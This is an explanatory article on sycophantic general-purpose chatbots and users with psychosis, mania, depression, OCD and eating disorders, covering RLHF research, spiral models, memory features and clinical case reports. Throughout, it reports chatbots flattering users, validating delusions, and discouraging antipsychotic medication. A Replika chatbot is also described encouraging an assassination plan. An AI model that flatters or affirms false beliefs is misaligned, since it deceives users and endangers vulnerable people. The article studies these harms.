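# General-purpose chatbots and users with psychiatric conditions: the risks, and whether knowing the user's history could help

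## Agreeable chatbots, psychiatric illness and memory: the background

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product sold for any use, such as drafting a letter, fixing code, planning a holiday or talking over a bad day. The best-known examples are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic). Their makers did not design them to treat mental illness, and no regulator has approved them for that purpose, but people with psychosis, bipolar disorder, depression and eating disorders use them too.

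Since 2023 some psychiatrists have worried in particular about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For most people, most of the time, the result is a wrong answer or some unearned praise. The harm could be much greater for someone who has begun to suspect that the neighbours are poisoning the water.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

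Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. This first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a "base model" that writes fluently but is a poor assistant. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model on example conversations and then adjust it to people's preferences.

In the preference step, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much. If raters prefer agreeable answers, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the chatbot becomes more likely to give them.

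Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical name for the procedure). In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward $r$:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

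Here $\beta$ stands for how hard the developers push towards high scores. Suppose a model goes along with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and suppose agreement earns one point more than correction. At $\beta = 1$, an agreeing answer gets about 2.7 times the relative weight of a correcting one, and agreement rises from 30% to 54%. At $\beta = 2$ it reaches 76%, without anyone having asked for flattery.

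The same arithmetic makes agreement rarer when corrections score higher, so a lot depends on how often agreeing replies get the higher score. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pressed a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring reply from larger and larger pools made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. These were trivia questions, though, and raters might treat a delusion more strictly or more gently than a wrong answer.

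Why would raters reward agreement at all? They may find it kinder, or they may simply share the user's mistake.

Human approval is probably not the whole explanation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of openly available models, from base model to release, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already leaned towards an answer that somebody had claimed in the prompt, and leaned further when that person was a professor. But base models mostly did not back down from a correct answer, whereas post-trained models did. When a user replied to a correct answer by proposing a wrong one, the post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of questions, against 12–52% when the same suggestion was included with the question. In one family of models, this backing down peaked after training on example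 conversations and preference training reduced it; in another, it grew at every stage. The main tests used small models and exchanges of only two turns, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to ChatGPT. Still, the tendency to back down, which post-training adds, is the one that matters most in a long conversation with somebody who is certain.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it conspicuously fawning. The company explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It described the resulting replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

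### Psychosis, delusion, mania and reality testing

Psychosis is a state of lost contact with reality, usually with delusions, hallucinations or both. A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a critical voice in an empty room. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence and that the person's culture does not explain. A common example, also used in *Understanding Psychosis* from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), is the belief that people on television are sending one special messages. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression can all bring on psychosis, as can lack of sleep, drugs and some prescription medicines. NIMH estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year.

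Delusions have long incorporated the technology of their day. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary on delusions about media, traces the pattern through radio, television and online platforms. Chatbots differ from television in that they reply to the user.

Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep, grand ideas and risky acts. A man in a manic episode might sleep three hours a night for a week, feel better than he ever has, and put his savings into a business idea he had only days earlier. Hypomania is a milder form. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or hypomania, usually alternating with depression.

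In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard describes posing to ChatGPT as a user with a manic idea for an "astro-crypto" company. The chatbot named the company AETHERIUM and wrote the investors' pitch. This was a single conversation and, as he admits, he was trying to prove a point, but it shows what agreement with such an idea can look like.

Reality testing is the ability to check whether a thought or perception matches the outside world. A woman whose reality testing works might hear her name called while alone at home, look in the hallway, find nobody and decide she must be tired. If her reality testing failed, she might conclude that someone had hidden a loudspeaker in the wall. People often test reality by asking someone else ("did you hear that?"), and they can now ask a chatbot at any hour, as many times as they like.

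### The same products, for everyone

People with a psychiatric diagnosis use the same ChatGPT as everyone else. *About Chatbot Psychosis* (Raicu, 2025) cites a figure of 800 million weekly users from OpenAI's chief executive. A population that large is bound to include many people who have a psychiatric illness or will soon develop one.

Surveys suggest that many people with psychiatric conditions use chatbots for mental health support. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed 812 patients with at least one diagnosed disorder at a psychotherapy outpatient clinic in Essen, Germany. They found that 30.1% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The clinic mainly sees conditions such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders, so the figure is weak evidence about people with psychosis. Lo, Yu and colleagues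 (2026), in *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, found that 66.2% of 511 young people (average age 15) attending psychiatric clinics in Hong Kong had used general chatbots for emotional concerns. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites two earlier surveys of adults with a past or present mental health condition, in which the figures were 49% in an American sample and 38% in a Dutch one. The results differ partly because of the respondents' ages and how each team worded its question.

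The closest evidence on psychosis concerns people at risk of it rather than people diagnosed with it. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), Buck and Maheux surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, using a screening questionnaire for early psychotic symptoms. Those who scored above the cutoff were no more likely than the rest to have tried generative AI. But among those who had tried it, 22% of the higher-scoring group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

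### Three ways a chatbot can "know" its user

Each time a user sends a message to a chatbot, the product assembles a stretch of text, which the language model uses to produce a reply. For practical purposes, any information the model has about a particular user must be in that text, since the model does not get to know people from one conversation to the next as a doctor does. This information can get into the text in three ways.

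Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder types, at two in the morning, "Should I register the company tonight?"

Forty minutes earlier, in the same chat, she mentioned that she had slept three hours and felt wonderful. The product sends the model the earlier messages along with the new one, so the input for its reply includes her remark about sleep. This is called conversation context, and it doesn't carry over if she opens a new chat.

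Stored memory means notes or past chats that a product automatically saves and feeds to the model in later conversations. For example, a user discusses a business idea in one chat, and the product saves the note "Is starting a travel company. Likes bold ideas." When she later asks a question in a new chat, the software places that note ahead of her question.

In January, when she was well, she wrote a few lines in a settings box: "I have bipolar disorder. If I say I don't need sleep, tell me to wait two days and to ring my sister." The product adds those lines too. She wrote them deliberately for the chatbot. They resemble an older practice in psychiatry, the advance statement, in which a person writes down while well how others should treat them if they become unwell.

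When the model starts its answer, all three are just text it has read, but they support different answers. The stored note favours the company. The remark about sleep is a warning sign only to a reader who knows what it means in her case. Only the January lines contain the diagnosis and an instruction about what to do.

ChatGPT's features fit the distinction between stored memory and deliberate text fairly well. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the product can pick up details by itself. For example, if a user mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, ChatGPT can later suggest a jellyfish for the child's birthday card. Users can also write "custom instructions" about who they are and how they want it to respond. Telling ChatGPT to remember something falls between the two. Users can view and delete memories or switch the feature off, but deleting a chat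 does not delete what ChatGPT remembered from it.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, including health details, unless the user explicitly asked. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it means that automatic memory could include a user's travel company and leave out their bipolar disorder.

### How the concern arose

Østergaard warned about chatbots and psychosis in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. As Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, he argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, creates a "cognitive dissonance" that might trigger psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot confirms their odd ideas. He had no verified cases and illustrated the argument with delusions he had made up, such as the belief that a foreign intelligence agency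 was spying on the user through the chatbot. He later described the concern at that stage as "merely based on speculation".

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on all of a user's past chats as well as its existing list of saved notes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed that ChatGPT could now behave as if it recalled earlier conversations. Paying customers got the feature first, and free users got a lighter version from 3 June. OpenAI released the fawning GPT-4o update on 25 April, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode, and by 29 April it had announced that it was withdrawing the update.

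Press reports multiplied over the next few months. The *New York Times* described a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT, which reportedly told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls sent to wake people inside a false world, and encouraged him to give up his medication. *Rolling Stone* wrote about people whose partners had come to see the chatbot as a divine guide. Østergaard was also hearing from users and their relatives, and that summer he published a follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025). In an interview for Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone tested it.

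Some of those affected blame the memory extension in particular. Harrison Dupré, in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, reports a phone call between two men who were both losing their wives to spiritual worlds built with ChatGPT, and who realised that both marriages had started to break down after the April update. The story is suggestive, but the timing cannot show whether memory was responsible, because the memory extension and the GPT-4o update arrived fifteen days apart and reporters were soon looking for cases. Harrison Dupré also notes crises linked to other companies' chatbots, including Gemini and Meta AI. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, one suspected cause, but memory and the general tendency to agree remain.

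Heavy chatbot use can coincide with a psychiatric episode for several reasons, so the timing alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused harm. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes a patient who takes a lot of showers when manic; the showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it. Heavy chatbot use could also be an early sign of an episode. It could instead make an episode worse or bring it forward, or, less probably in Sarma's view, start one in a person with no vulnerability. For this reason Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis".

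The other question is whether knowing the user's history could reduce the harm. A chatbot that could see the January lines might answer the two-in-the-morning question very differently from one that could see only the note from March. But history can also make the problem worse. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on how AI-associated delusions might develop, proposes the term "hyperpersonalized generation" for output tailored to a user's own ideas, history and characteristics. The psychiatrists are afraid of replies that closely fit a deluded person's ideas.

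## Theories of how agreement could worsen an illness

Most research on how a chatbot might bring on or worsen psychosis is theoretical. In August 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* counted seven articles on the subject. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots with invented users. This section covers the theories because they differ on who is at risk and which remedies would help.

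### Mutual belief amplification

Folie à deux is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, a process they call bidirectional belief amplification. Two of them had seen such a pattern in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at their UK clinics.

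Like most people, chatbot users give extra weight to information that fits what they already think (confirmation bias), reason their way towards comforting conclusions, and treat things that talk as if they had minds. Illness can add to this. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence, which psychologists call "jumping to conclusions". Many people with psychiatric diagnoses are also isolated, so they have more reason to talk to a chatbot and fewer people to check an idea with. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them.

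The chatbot agrees with the user in fluent, confident prose. A friend's confidence is usually some evidence that the friend is right, but a chatbot often sounds confident whether or not it is accurate. The chatbot also adapts to the conversation so far, so if the user writes like a detective, its replies begin to read like those of a detective's partner.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his team didn't invite him to lunch and that it felt intentional. The chatbot replies that his instinct makes sense and that exclusion is often subtle. This makes him a little surer, and in his next message he mentions two other slights that he would have shrugged off a week earlier. The chatbot's second reply draws on the whole conversation, which now includes three slights and his greater certainty, so it is more suspicious of his team than the first. He takes it for an independent opinion, although most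 of it came from his own messages.

Dohnány and colleagues opened a set of simulated conversations with the lunch complaint. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the users, who had varying levels of paranoia, and the chatbot, which had one of six personas ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, according to a preprint of the same paper (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025). The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user, where zero would mean no influence.

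This is weak evidence about people because no people took part and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage the paranoia. But it suggests that this model's replies grow more suspicious when it is given suspicious text. Dohnány and colleagues describe much of their proposal as speculative and do not know how common the loop is.

*Characterizing the spiral* cautions against taking the term "folie à deux" literally. In the classic condition, one person develops a delusion and passes it to another. A chatbot has no beliefs, so it can neither pass on a delusion nor acquire one. The comparison does capture how far an idea can drift when nobody in the conversation objects to it.

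### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop needs human bias, using a mathematical model without any. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

The model concerns a single yes-or-no question. The paper's example is vaccine safety, but suppose instead that a woman is wondering whether her neighbours are poisoning her water. In fact they are not. Each round of conversation has four steps:

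1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 60% sure of the poisoning, she voices that suspicion 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts, such as a clean water test or a neighbour standing by the stopcock.
3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot flatters her: it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
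4. She updates her belief.

The update is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}(\text{poisoning})}{p_{t+1}(\text{no poisoning})} = \frac{p(\text{reply} \mid \text{poisoning})}{p(\text{reply} \mid \text{no poisoning})} \times \frac{p_t(\text{poisoning})}{p_t(\text{no poisoning})}$$

The middle fraction depends on how she thinks the chatbot chooses its replies. At first, Chandra and colleagues assume a "naïve" user, who believes that it always picks a true fact at random. They also assume that any one fact points towards poisoning with probability 3/5 if the neighbours are guilty and 2/5 if they are innocent. Each reply that points towards poisoning therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5. If she starts undecided and every reply supports the suspicion, her confidence grows like this:

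| Replies supporting the suspicion | Odds of poisoning | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

An honest chatbot could also give her five misleading facts in a row by bad luck, but if the neighbours are innocent, the chance is only about 1% (0.4⁵). If the chatbot always flatters, the chance is about 13%. Her first opinion is equally likely to be the suspicion or its opposite, but if it is the suspicion, she ends the round 60% sure of it and is more likely to voice it again.

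Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with a chatbot that never flattered, but it happened in half the conversations with one that always did. In the other half, the user became equally convinced of the truth. Even a chatbot that flattered in 10% of its replies misled users measurably more often than an honest one. A chatbot that made up claims at random also misled users, but less often than one that made up claims to agree with them.

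#### Two remedies in the model

The first remedy is a chatbot that reports only true facts but still chooses the ones the user will like. This reduced false convictions, but they still became more common as flattery increased.

In the model, when the woman voices her suspicion, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the truthful flatterer's two facts points towards poisoning, compared with 40% for a single fact picked at random. When she voices the innocent explanation, the same chatbot can find her a reassuring fact 84% of the time. Constant truthful flattery therefore helps a user who already leans towards the truth but harms one who leans the other way. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the poisoning, the next true fact she hears is more likely to strengthen the belief than to weaken it. A person at the start of a psychotic episode may well begin the conversation above that threshold.

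The second remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may flatter her. She does not know how often it does, so she estimates this as she goes along and discounts its replies accordingly. She did much better than the naïve user, but chatbots that flattered in 10–50% of their replies still led her to false certainty more often than an honest one did. Heavier flattery misled her less because she noticed it. When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies, the chatbot that flattered using only true statements misled warned users more often than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

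Real users have had trouble with this too. Eugene Torres, the accountant in the *New York Times* report, came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but he kept getting worse.

#### What the model leaves out

The woman in the model has no illness, feelings or need for sleep, and the chatbot is her only source of evidence for all 100 rounds. Evidence from other people, such as a neighbour inviting her in for tea or a sister drinking the water, could change the result. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a mathematical follow-up, includes outside evidence. In its equations, flattery beyond a critical threshold entrenches the user's starting belief, but strong enough outside evidence can reverse it.

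A more serious gap for psychiatry is that the model doesn't explain why someone stays certain. After twelve supporting replies the woman is 99% sure, and twelve opposing replies would bring her back to 50%, whereas a delusion would persist. The model therefore describes how a healthy person could come to believe something strange better than it describes an established delusion.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a rational person who sees only examples chosen to fit her current guess becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction on 557 participants, using a version of a classic puzzle in which people must discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and is then shown 8, 10, 12 feels confirmed, though the rule might be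 any rising numbers. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. This supports the basic mechanism in people, although the puzzle gave participants no reason to be frightened.

### From practical use to fixation

The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues drew on 20 cases reported in the media for their 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. As *Characterizing the spiral* summarises it, the review describes a path from first use, through "epistemic drift", to changes in behaviour. Epistemic drift is a gradual shift in what seems true or plausible to a person.

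According to Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, an account of the review's preprint, the path tends to begin when help with everyday tasks builds trust and the user moves on to personal or philosophical questions. The replies then dwell on whatever themes hold the user's interest, which leads to more use. In *Delusions by design?*, an abstract on the same research, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) report that sycophancy and memory features often reinforced conviction as the fixation grew. They suggest that people with psychosis may be especially susceptible because they are quick to see intention behind events, and chatbot replies read as if someone were behind them.

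The preprint also describes two mechanisms that matter most when thinking is already disordered. First, a chatbot by default responds to the most sensible reading it can find of a garbled message, where a friend would usually ask what it meant, so the sender never learns that the message made no sense. Second, because the delusional content builds up gradually, it may never trigger the safety measures that a sudden bizarre claim would.

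In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Morrin called the effect "a sort of echo chamber for one", but chatbots also add material that the user did not supply. *Characterizing the spiral* describes a man who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt. The chatbot agreed that the receipt needed analysis, then claimed to find references in it to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. The Bayesian model covers only a single question, so it does not account for this kind of invention.

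Press reports are weak evidence for a theory because journalists pick dramatic stories, and nobody knows how many people used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. Morrin's group cautiously interprets the cases as reinforcement of delusional beliefs rather than new cases of schizophrenia, partly because most of the people described had delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought.

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a later theoretical paper from the same group, considers why one chatbot might be more persuasive than another. It treats each reply as testimony, to which the user gives more or less weight, and suggests that a warm tone and a long memory make the testimony seem more reliable. In the Bayesian model the weight is fixed, and each supporting reply multiplies the odds by 1.5. If a chatbot's memory of a user made her trust it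 more, so that each reply multiplied the odds by 3, she would pass 99% after five supporting replies instead of twelve. The effect of memory on this weight is a hypothesis. If it is correct, the same false reply would do more harm coming from a chatbot that seems to know its user.

### How the mechanism might differ by condition

These theories are mainly about delusions. Other conditions would need different versions of the loop, and the evidence for those versions is much thinner.

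In mania, the loop may involve behaviour as much as belief. Morrin and colleagues know of cases resembling manic episodes in which a person worked with a chatbot on a project of enormous personal importance and neglected food, sleep and other people. Some of these people had no clear delusion. The chatbot is available all night and does not suggest stopping until morning, so an excited person can keep working, and losing sleep is a risk factor for psychosis. This fits the stress-vulnerability model, in which stress triggers illness in people already predisposed to it. Hudon and Stip (2025) also use this model as a framework for AI-associated psychosis. The observations come from a small number of cases, and the idea that the chatbot prolongs the episode is conjecture, since a manic person might have stayed up all night anyway.

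When a user is depressed, agreement may look like sympathy rather than flattery. For example, if a woman writes that she is a burden to her family, a chatbot might reply that it makes sense she feels that way, given how much they have had to do for her. The reply is kind, but it accepts her claim. Chandra and colleagues point to research on "co-rumination", in which teenage friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. They hope others will extend their model to co-rumination, so applying the idea to chatbots is still conjecture. If chatbots have a similar effect, truthful replies alone would not help much, because a depressed person can find many true facts that seem to justify feeling hopeless.

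Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves unwanted, distressing thoughts and repeated acts, such as asking for reassurance, that relieve the distress for a while. For example, a man afraid of contamination might ask a chatbot whether he could have caught something from a door handle. The chatbot correctly tells him that it is very unlikely. He feels better for ten minutes, then wonders whether he described the handle properly and asks again. Clinicians generally treat this cycle as part of the illness, because the person learns from each answer that he cannot bear the doubt without one. The conversation could harm him even if every reply is accurate, and a chatbot will answer the fortieth question as readily as the first. Morrin and colleagues mention reassurance-seeking only as something clinicians might mistake for AI psychosis, so the rest of this account is inferred from how OCD works.

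Eating disorders are the most speculative case. Here the chatbot might agree with a goal rather than a belief. For example, a user might ask for a stricter meal plan, and the chatbot, which can't see how thin she is, might treat the request as ordinary dieting and praise her discipline. A fact-check would find no errors in the plan's calculations, and the same request would be harmless from most people, so the chatbot could recognise the danger only if it knew something about her.

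### Radio, television and a medium that answers

Some psychologists doubt that any of this needs a new theory. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* cites the long history of delusions about radio and television, and describes AI psychosis as a familiar illness in a contemporary form. One explanation, quoted in *Characterizing the spiral*, is that people who have experiences they cannot understand use the technology of the day to explain them. On this view, the technology shapes what the delusion is about but does not cause it, so a man who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him might have believed the same of a newsreader in 1975.

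The objection is strong when the chatbot is only the subject of the delusion, but weaker when the chatbot helps build it. A newsreader reads the same bulletin whatever the listener believes. Radio therefore resembles the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations that made up claims at random, because its output could mislead but did not depend on the user's opinion. For naïve users, the flattering chatbot was more dangerous than this one at every level of flattery, and the only difference was that it responded to what they had said. The comparison with radio is imperfect, because a person with delusions can hear confirmation in almost any broadcast. But he has to supply that confirmation himself, whereas a chatbot can put it in writing for him.

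*AI psychosis is not a new threat* concedes that interactivity could change the risk, since chatbots make it easier to go along with a delusion as if it were true.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) offers one reason why a chatbot's answer might matter so much. She starts from the idea that people do part of their thinking with the help of objects and other people. A notebook can store a memory, but a spouse can also confirm that things happened that way. A chatbot seems to do both. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Unlike a diary, the chatbot encouraged him, assuring him that he was "well trained", and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

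Flatterers and online forums also respond to a person's beliefs, and people fell into shared delusions long before computers. According to Morrin and colleagues, chatbots differ because their validation often just reflects the user's own version of a belief, whereas a community holds its members to some common version. Other people also lose interest, disagree, and stop to sleep.

Heavy use could still be a sign of an episode, like the extra showers Sarma's patient takes when manic. Morrin and colleagues suggest that someone whose world is becoming strange and frightening might turn to a chatbot for certainty. They advise clinicians to record what happens when the person stops using the chatbot for a while. They suggest that a short break may weaken the delusion in some cases, as expected if the conversation had been sustaining it. In other cases the delusion persists, which would fit with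 the chatbot having supplied only its theme.

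## Case reports and hospital records

Until late 2025, most information about AI-associated psychosis came from journalists. Psychiatrists have since published cases from their own clinics, and teams in Denmark and the United States have searched hospital records for more cases. A treating doctor can check a patient's past diagnoses, medicines and sleep, which newspaper stories often leave out. In a few cases, the doctor has also read the patient's chatbot conversations.

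### A woman searching for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and ADHD, but had never had psychosis or mania.

Ms. A started using GPT-4o after a period on call that had left her badly short of sleep. Many of her questions were mundane, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night on this, giving ChatGPT details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy".

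ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also produced a long list of traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were becoming available. As she grew more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated and talking fast, and she believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days.

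Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred after Batman's butler. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep because of air travel, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

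Sleep loss and the stimulant were present both times, but the second episode developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues accept that this is evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But after reading the chats that preceded the first episode, they conclude that the chatbot helped the delusions to form. The relapse doesn't refute this, because by then she had already held the belief once and had stopped taking the antipsychotic, so she may have needed much less encouragement. Nobody can know whether two sleepless nights and a stimulant would have been enough to cause the first episode.

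### A treatment that seemed not to work

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose psychosis began before his heavy chatbot use, so the chatbot cannot have started it. When he arrived at the clinic, he already believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission", and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. His only earlier psychiatric problem was social anxiety. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone.

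Six weeks later he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas do not name the product). He described it as "the only person that understands me". When he raised worries about his medication, the chatbot agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. The drug may have appeared to fail because he wasn't taking enough of it.

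His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take the drug. They also taught him why chatbots tend to agree with their users, and worked with him to set limits on his chatbot use. Over about three months he became less certain of his delusions, and his stability closely followed how consistently he accepted the injections.

That pattern suggests that missed doses were a large part of the problem, but it is weaker evidence about why he missed them. Many people with psychosis do not think they are ill and see no reason to take medication, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas say this could have contributed. They mention no transcript of the chats. Because the medication, the teaching and the chatbot use all changed at about the same time, it is impossible to tell from his recovery how much cutting back on the chatbot helped.

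### A manic episode after a drug binge

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes better evidence of what the chatbot wrote, because the patient gave Shah and Morrin the transcript. He was a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he had taken about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms and a liquid preparation of the same drug, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over six nights he slept a total of roughly five hours. He also had gambling debts and stress at work, and a parent had died a few years earlier. By the time his partner and a friend took him to the emergency department, he believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

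The transcript begins after the drug binge, so this conversation cannot have prompted it. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, telling him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But when he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it told him that mania usually brings a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It thus treated his doubt about his own state, which might have led him to accept help, as evidence that he was well. He also asked whether its answers were correct, and it assured him that they were correct for his situation.

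ChatGPT discouraged the patient from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused it in the emergency department and said a chatbot's advice was one influence on his decision. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act. Over two weeks of treatment, his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas subsided.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode, and point out that sleep loss and stress can each contribute to mania too. There is better evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment, since he reported this at the time and the transcript contains the advice. But he refused olanzapine again weeks later, in a private hospital, and recovered without it. Shah and Morrin do not attribute that later refusal to a chatbot, so some doubt remains about the chatbot's effect on his treatment.

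The man later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He also reported entering the same prompt into a different language model and getting a suggestion to talk to a doctor.

### Sleep loss as a route for harm

Chatbot use can cause sleep loss, which is often treated as a rival explanation for a user's symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and strange behaviour. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up at night "for 5 hours speaking to it".

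She also had a probable viral illness, a taste for highly caffeinated drinks and a family history of mood disorder. About two months later she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Given that diagnosis, she might well have had a manic episode at some point without any chatbot. But if the late-night conversations made her sleep less, and the lost sleep helped bring on the episode, the chatbot contributed to the episode's timing regardless of what its replies contained. Mania also keeps people awake, so the lost sleep may instead have been a symptom of the episode.

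Similarly, the effects of sleep loss and the chatbot cannot be separated in Ms. A's history. She was already short of sleep when she opened ChatGPT, and she spent the next sleepless night talking to it.

### Four roles for the chatbot

These patients differ so much that a single label may hide what happened to them. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, has proposed a typology with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux. In *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (2026), they classify cases by the part the chatbot played:

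- Catalyst: it sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person.
- Amplifier: it worsens psychiatric symptoms that a person already has. One of their examples is an Australian woman in the early stages of psychosis, whose distorted beliefs a chatbot validated.
- Coauthor: it helps to develop a harmful story over time, as Replika did with Jaswant Singh Chail's assassination plan.
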